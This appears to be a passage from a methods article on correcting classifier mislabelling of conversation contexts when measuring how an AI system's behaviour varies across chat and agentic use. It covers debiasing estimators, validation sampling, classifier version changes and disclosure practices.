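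These corrections depend on how the analyst chose the sample. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced DSL, requires every document to have a known, non-zero chance of receiving an expert label. If researchers pick 100 of 10,000 documents at random, each has a 1% chance. A stratified sample also meets the requirement if it is weighted appropriately. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that correcting predictions with the same data used to train the model makes the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow.

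Overwriting the classifier's label wherever a human label exists does not correct the estimate. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that the remaining labels can still bias it. In a log of 100,000 conversations, replacing 600 labels would move the gap from 14 to about 14.04.

Estimates are less precise when they don't rely on assumptions about the errors. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the 20-point gap, assuming 600 reference labels, a very large log, random errors of 15% and a standard deviation of 20 points within each context.

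| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Reference labels alone | ±3.2 |
| Predict-Then-Debias, best weighting | ±2.4 |
| Matrix inversion | ±1.6 |

The "best weighting" is a tuning step that gives the classifier's labels less influence when they are less informative. With enough data, the corrected estimate is then at least as precise as one based on the reference labels alone.

Kluger and colleagues tested their method, Predict-Then-Debias, on housing data in which two predictors, night-time lights and road density, were estimated from satellite images. Each of 10,000 simulations used 40,000 records, 1,500 of them with accurate measurements. The uncorrected estimates consistently overstated the effect of night-time lights. Estimates from the 1,500 accurate records alone were unbiased but varied so much that some were further from the truth than the uncorrected ones. Predict-Then-Debias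 estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less than those from the accurate records alone.

### Do the guarantees cover variance components?

PPI's guarantees cover quantities that minimise a convex loss function, such as means, quantiles and many regression coefficients. Kluger and colleagues point out that this condition can fail when predicted values are used as explanatory variables in a regression, as context labels are in the variance model. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), DSL can handle a mislabelled explanatory variable by correcting the equations that define the estimate. Predict-Then-Debias covers a broad class of estimators, including means, correlations and regression coefficients.

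No published work appears to extend these methods to variance components. The closest is *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which deals with grouped data, such as several conversations from one user. In such data, standard intervals from PPI++, a refined version of PPI, contain the true value far less often than they should. The paper derives valid intervals, even when only some items in a group have reference labels. But it adjusts for similarity within groups in order to estimate another quantity, whereas a variance decomposition has to estimate that similarity.

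Analysts with a fixed set of contexts and observers can avoid much of this problem by correcting the average in each cell, for which the guarantees do hold, and calculating the context, observer and interaction variances from the corrected averages. This method fails when the true variance component is at or near zero, because noise in either direction then increases the estimated variance and ordinary intervals become unreliable. It also doesn't help an analyst who treats two contexts as a sample from many, since checking more conversations doesn't add contexts.

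The methods also need a reasonably large expert-labelled sample. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared DSL with PPI on four text datasets, using labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. On average, both came closer to the result from a full set of expert labels than a small expert-labelled sample did. DSL usually had the smaller error, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than both PPI and the small expert sample alone, and the researchers could not identify why. The models labelled outcomes for a logistic regression, and the researchers did not test hierarchical models, which include the mixed model.

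### Imperfect validation samples

Reference labels from users who choose to answer a question are not a random sample. Suppose a log contains 5,000 chats and 5,000 agentic conversations, the classifier mislabels 15% of each, and users confirm the context of 10% of the chats but only 2% of the agentic conversations.

| | Labelled chat | Labelled agentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as chat | 425 | 75 | 500 |
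| Confirmed as agentic | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Among the confirmed conversations, the "agentic" label is only 53% pure and the "chat" label 97%. An analyst who used these purities would calculate a λ of 0.50 and a gap of 28 points. But the error matrix is still correct, since the classifier labelled 85% of each true context correctly. The full log is split evenly between the two labels, so with these error rates half of its conversations must truly be agentic. Both purities in the full log are therefore 85%, and the corrected gap is 20 points.

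Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes*, use the same reasoning for a medical trial. Clinicians at 30 children's clinics recorded whether they had delivered a firearm-safety programme at about 47,000 visits, but only 4,621 parents answered a survey about receiving it. Parents who received the programme may have been more willing to answer. The correction allows for this if the clinician's record didn't influence who answered among parents with the same experience of the programme and the same measured characteristics. Similarly, the classifier's label must not affect who confirms the context among cases with the same true context and recorded features, such as language. If users' answers and the classifier's errors both depend on what the AI did, the analyst also has to measure the error rates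 separately for each behaviour.

The error rates differed between the two arms of the trial. When parents said they had received the programme, clinicians had recorded it 84% of the time in one arm and 58% in the other. In simulations, assuming the same error rates for everyone produced clear bias. Leaving out characteristics that affected the errors lowered the estimate of an effect of about 17 percentage points by roughly 6 points. When about 40% of the records were wrong and the validation subset was small, the correction failed or gave an impossible effect in 0.4% of simulated datasets. The paper deals with yes-or-no outcomes, so its estimator does not apply directly to context labels.

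Reference labels can also be wrong. If annotators mislabel 3% of each context at random, their labels show a gap of 18.8 points, and Predict-Then-Debias corrects towards that figure instead of 20. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem for DSL. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes using several imperfect measurements in place of a perfect one.

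If the random validation sample has at least a few hundred conversations per observer, a sensible default is to correct the averages with Predict-Then-Debias and compare the result with that of matrix inversion. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the classification errors probably depend on behaviour, and the matrix inversion result is the less trustworthy of the two. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected estimates alongside the corrected ones.

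| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inversion | Errors unrelated to behaviour, or error rates known for each behaviour | Error matrix for each observer | λ close to zero; averages outside the scale |
| Calibrated probabilities as predictors | Errors unrelated to behaviour | Probabilities checked against reference labels | Stated probabilities differ from observed shares |
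| Maximum likelihood | Correct models of scores and errors | Scores and labels, some with reference labels | Results change when the error model gains a variable |
| Multiple imputation | Correct imputation model that includes the scores | Same as maximum likelihood | Gap smaller than the uncorrected one |
| Misclassification SIMEX | Errors unrelated to behaviour; suitable curve | Error matrix | Different curves give different answers |
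| Predict-Then-Debias, DSL | Known, non-zero chance of checking each conversation | At least 200 reference labels, preferably more | A few heavily weighted conversations drive the result |
| Error matrix from a non-random sample | Classifier's label does not affect who is checked, given the true context and recorded features | Reference labels from every context and observer | Error rates differ between groups that respond at different rates |

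## Deciding whether the labels are good enough

Labels may be accurate enough to show that an AI system behaves differently in chat and in agentic use, but not accurate enough to show by how much. An analyst therefore has to set a separate accuracy threshold for each claim.

*Large Language Model Hacking* gives evidence that accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a conclusion is right. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 gave the wrong conclusion half the time. When the researchers modelled what predicts a wrong conclusion, F1 accounted for only 7.7% of the explained variance.

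Borderline results were the least reliable. Where human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive close to 70% of the time. Some of these reversals matter little, since a p-value can cross 0.05 even when the estimate has barely changed. The models tested are also old now, and GPT-4o was among the strongest. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but it will be no easier to tell from their F1 scores where the mistakes fall.

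### Claims about the size of the difference

Random mislabelling multiplies the context variance by λ², so keeping at least 80% of that variance requires a λ of at least √0.80, or about 0.89. With two equally common contexts, the error rate can be at most about 5%.

| Context variance kept | Lowest λ | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 14.6% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.6% |

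The whole confidence interval for the error rate should lie below the limit. If a classifier mislabels 3% of conversations, an analyst needs to check about 215 conversations to rule out an error rate above 5.3%. If it mislabels 4%, the analyst needs to check about 900.

A claim that only ranks the components can tolerate much more labelling error. In the running example, context ranks above the observers until the error rate reaches 25%, even without correction.

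Labels that miss the limit may still be usable after correction. In the running example, checking 149 conversations put the corrected context variance between 74 and 143. The observer variance is 25, so this range supports the claim that context matters more than the observer, but it is too wide to show that context matters four times as much.

Anthropic takes a similar view of the classifiers it introduced in January 2026 for features such as task complexity and autonomy. It tested them mainly for "directional accuracy", on small samples that did not fully represent its traffic, and warns against treating any of the measures as exact. Such labels can support the claim that one group of tasks is more complex than another, but they are weak evidence for a variance component.

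### Claims that the contexts differ at all

Errors unrelated to behaviour can't create a difference between two contexts, so the analyst mainly needs enough data to detect a real one. At a λ of 0.7, detecting a given true gap takes about twice as many conversations as it would with perfect labels.

Behaviour-dependent errors need a threshold of their own. Suppose the AI acts without asking in a proportion p of conversations in both contexts, and that acting raises the chance of an "agentic" label by d. If a proportion q of all labels are "agentic", then

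false gap = d × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

In the earlier log with no true difference, d was 0.20, p was 0.30 and q was 0.46, so the false gap was 17 percentage points. If swapping the AI's replies had shown that d was at most 0.05, the errors could have produced a gap of only about 4 points. Most of an observed 17-point gap would then need another explanation.

### Claims that observers disagree by context

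Suppose the scores of A and B have an interaction variance of 7.84, which means interaction effects of ±2.8 points. The gap between contexts is wider for A, whose labels are also purer, so the difference in purity may have caused the interaction. If the true gap is 20 points, the false interaction effect is 10 times the difference in purity.

| Difference in purity | False effect | False variance | Effect left over | Variance left over |
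|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | ±0.5 | 0.25 | ±2.3 | 5.29 |
| 25 points | ±2.5 | 6.25 | ±0.3 | 0.09 |

The finding holds with a difference of 5 points, but a difference of 25 points explains nearly all of it. The analyst should subtract the effects before squaring, because subtracting the variances directly (7.84 − 6.25) would leave 1.59 and make the second finding look much stronger than it is.

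The estimated difference in purity has a margin of error of about 7 points if 200 conversations are checked per observer and purities are around 85%, so a measured difference of 5 points could really be 12. That would produce a false effect of ±1.2 and still leave ±1.6, so the claim would stand. The calculation should use the corrected gap of 20 points, because mislabelling shrinks the measured gap, and using that smaller gap would underestimate the false effect.

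### If the labels fall short

An analyst can drop the inferred labels and keep only recorded contexts. This removes classifier error but limits the comparison to contexts the records distinguish, and the groups may still differ in other ways. For example, when Anthropic compared its chat app with its API in January 2026, Claude judged 67% of tasks successful in the app and 49% on the API. But app transcripts could include many turns, while each API record was a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so some of the apparent API failures may have been unfinished work.

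Merging categories that the classifier confuses also removes errors, but it hides any real difference between them. In the earlier example with three contexts, ordinary chat and chat with search both averaged 60 and agentic use averaged 40. Merging the two kinds of chat loses nothing. Merging search with agentic use produces groups that average 60 and 50, and preserves only 25% of the context variance. That is less than the 37% that remained when the classifier confused the two, although the merged labels are at least correct. Merging therefore works best for contexts in which the system behaves similarly, which the analyst can check in the conversations that have reference labels.

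A third option is to exclude unclear cases. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend letting the model answer "cannot judge". Analysts can also find unclear cases by labelling each conversation with several prompts and checking whether the answers agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 64 prompts per text and found that a model's answers often varied most on texts that people also found ambiguous. The strength and even the direction of this relationship depended on the model, so analysts should check it against human labels before using disagreement between prompts to exclude cases.

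Excluding unclear cases can change the true gap. Suppose a fifth of the agentic conversations are unclear and average 52, while the clear ones average 37. Together they average 40. If clear and unclear chats both average 60, excluding the unclear conversations widens the true gap from 20 points to 23, and even perfect labels for the remaining conversations would give a gap of 23.

Finally, the analyst can report a range of estimates, based either on the uncertainty in the error matrix or on the results from several models and prompts. The range may be too wide to be useful, or may exclude the true value if the models make the same mistakes. The analyst should choose the models and prompts in advance and publish every result, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to find a difference that doesn't exist. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, at least one combination of model and prompt produced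 a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference.

### Assigning the context

Researchers can avoid classifying contexts by assigning them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose between two options as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or in a "neutral" condition with no writing task. A line at the top of the prompt named the task, and a line after the options told the model to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing.

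One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. The other compared 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved in different regions and an AI avoiding shutdown. The models compared every pair many times in each context and in both orders, for a total of more than 1.2 million choices.

In the country experiment, the researchers compared each model's choices on each trait between every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, from 25% for the smaller Llama model to 55% for Claude. For the larger Llama model, they also tested rewording the prompt and changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness.

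| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The 5% for temperature is about what chance alone would produce. Context clearly had more influence than either of the other changes. However, the test used only the trials in which the answer stayed the same when the options swapped places, about 80% of the total, so it leaves out the choices on which the models were least consistent.

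The overall rankings of the 50 outcomes were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Because each outcome had ten pairs in which this could happen, the share of individual comparisons that were significant, 21.9%, is a better guide to how common the shifts were.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equivalent to a life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, though the typical difference between two contexts was 1.55 times. When nine models wrote free-form texts, their scores for emotion and personality differed between contexts by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. The effect of context on forced choices may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on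 ordinary writing.

The 37% is the proportion of tests that reached significance, which would tend to rise with more repetitions even if the models' preferences stayed the same. Neither this figure nor the others are variance components, so to compare context with observers, a researcher would have to put behaviour scores from the assigned contexts into the variance model.

Assigned contexts also leave out much of what makes real settings different. Telling a model that it is writing a Reddit post doesn't supply the user's earlier messages, the follow-up questions or the consequences of a bad answer. People also use different products for different tasks, whereas Trhlik and colleagues deliberately kept the questions the same. All four of their named contexts were writing tasks in English, so the study doesn't cover agentic use. They also weighted the contexts equally, although real traffic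 isn't evenly distributed. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects.

An analyst can recover some realism by running real opening requests in both a chat setup and an agent setup with simulated tools. Suppose the invented system's scores differ by 8 points between the two setups, compared with 20 points in the logs. If the setups resemble the real products, the other 12 points probably come from differences in users, tasks and later turns. The experiment estimates how the setting changes the system's behaviour on the same request, while the logs show how its behaviour differs between settings in actual use. A study should state which of these it measures.

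### When a validation result expires

A validation result applies to one classifier and one body of traffic. A new model can label very differently from its predecessor, even when both come from the same company. On one of the business-strategy tasks that Camuffo and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 and Claude 4 agreed on only 35% of labels (κ = 0.09), while OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini agreed on 90% (κ = 0.61). These are old models and the paper is a preliminary draft, but the low agreement between the Claude models is a reason to repeat the validation whenever the model changes.

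A new prompt needs testing too. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning could produce significantly different labels, especially in tasks that require interpretation. A majority vote across prompts made the labels more stable but did not remove the problem. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in wrong conclusions. This means that no style was reliably safer, but it does not show that changing a prompt is harmless.

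The classifier may also change without the analyst's knowledge. *OLAF* (2025), a proposed framework for labelling software-engineering data, notes that updates can alter a model's behaviour without changing its identifier. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives a similar warning about commercial cloud models. So recording the version is necessary, but it may not reveal a change.

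A change in the mix of traffic can change the purity of the labels even if the error matrix remains correct. In Anthropic's June 2026 Index, tax requests were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Suppose they make up 4% of traffic in mid-April and 0.5% in May, and a classifier finds 90% of them while wrongly labelling 1% of everything else as tax. The "tax" label would be 79% pure in April but only 31% pure in May. If the error rates are unchanged, the analyst can recalculate the purities without checking more conversations.

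A new product can change the error rates as well, because its conversations may be unlike any in the validation sample. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long agentic tasks, and calls classifying this work a "moving target". A classifier validated on short chats needs to be validated again on a sample from a product whose sessions last for hours.

### Testing old and new classifiers on the same conversations

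An overlap test shows how much of a change in the results comes from a change of classifier. The analyst should run it before the provider withdraws the old model:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations from each observer, and some older ones if the study compares periods.
2. Label every conversation with both classifiers, giving each the input it would normally receive.
3. Calculate the variance components twice from the same behaviour scores, once with each set of labels.
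4. Have annotators label the conversations on which the classifiers disagree, without showing them either classifier's answer.

Suppose the old and new classifiers disagree on 110 of 1,000 conversations. There are only two contexts, so one classifier must be right each time. If the annotators agree with the new classifier on 80 and the old one on 30, the new one makes 50 fewer errors, an improvement of 5 percentage points, give or take 2. Conversations that both classifiers mislabel don't affect this difference, but they count towards each classifier's error rate. To estimate the new classifier's rate, the analyst still needs an earlier validation result or an annotated sample of the conversations on which the two agree.

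If the old rate was 15%, the new one is about 10%. The labelled gap in the running example then grows from 14 points to 16, even though the AI system hasn't changed.

If the classifiers disagree on 2% of conversations, the overall error rate can have risen by at most 2 percentage points. But the disagreements could all fall in one rare context. If that context makes up 5% of traffic, 40% of its labels could have changed, so each context needs its own comparison.

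*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind. Its classifier distinguishes automation, in which users hand a task to Claude, from augmentation, in which users and Claude work on it together. The new classifier, Sonnet 4, labelled 49% of the August 2025 conversations as automation, while the old one, Sonnet 3.7, labelled 45% of the same conversations that way. The finding of a significant rise in users delegating whole tasks held with both classifiers.

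The report's claim that automation had overtaken augmentation is less secure. About 4% of the conversations fitted neither category. If the old classifier also put about 4% in neither category, it would have labelled 51% as augmentation, and augmentation would still have been ahead of automation.

For the November 2025 data, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 for labelling, and the automation share fell from 49% to 45%. The previous switch had moved this share by 4 points, as much as the whole fall, although Anthropic notes that changing the model tends to have modest effects. The share of conversations in which users delegated whole tasks fell by 7 points, which is harder to attribute to the classifier alone. Labelling the November conversations with Sonnet 4 as well would show how much of each fall was real.

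The analyst can check for unannounced changes to the classifier by relabelling a fixed set of conversations every month. Camuffo and colleagues recommend rerunning such an audit set whenever the model version changes and publishing the results from before and after. Labelling the set twice on the same day shows how much the labels vary when the classifier hasn't changed.

### What to disclose

Readers often can't judge a study's labels from what it publishes. *OLAF* reports that papers often leave the prompt, model version or settings underspecified. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, 48 of the 85 reviewed papers that recommended labelling with language models did not deal with validation. A report that compares behaviour across contexts should disclose:

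- the source of each context label (recorded, inferred or assigned) and, for inferred labels, the model version, full prompt, settings, input limits and dates of use;
- the source of the reference labels, how the analyst drew the sample, what the annotators could see and how often they disagreed or answered "unclear";
- the error matrix for each observer, as counts with sampling weights, and the error rates by behaviour within each true context;
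- the context, observer and interaction components before and after correction, with confidence intervals and the correction method;
- any merged categories or excluded conversations, and the results from every classifier and prompt tried;
- the date of the last validation, and any later change to the classifier, product or traffic, with the results of overlap tests.
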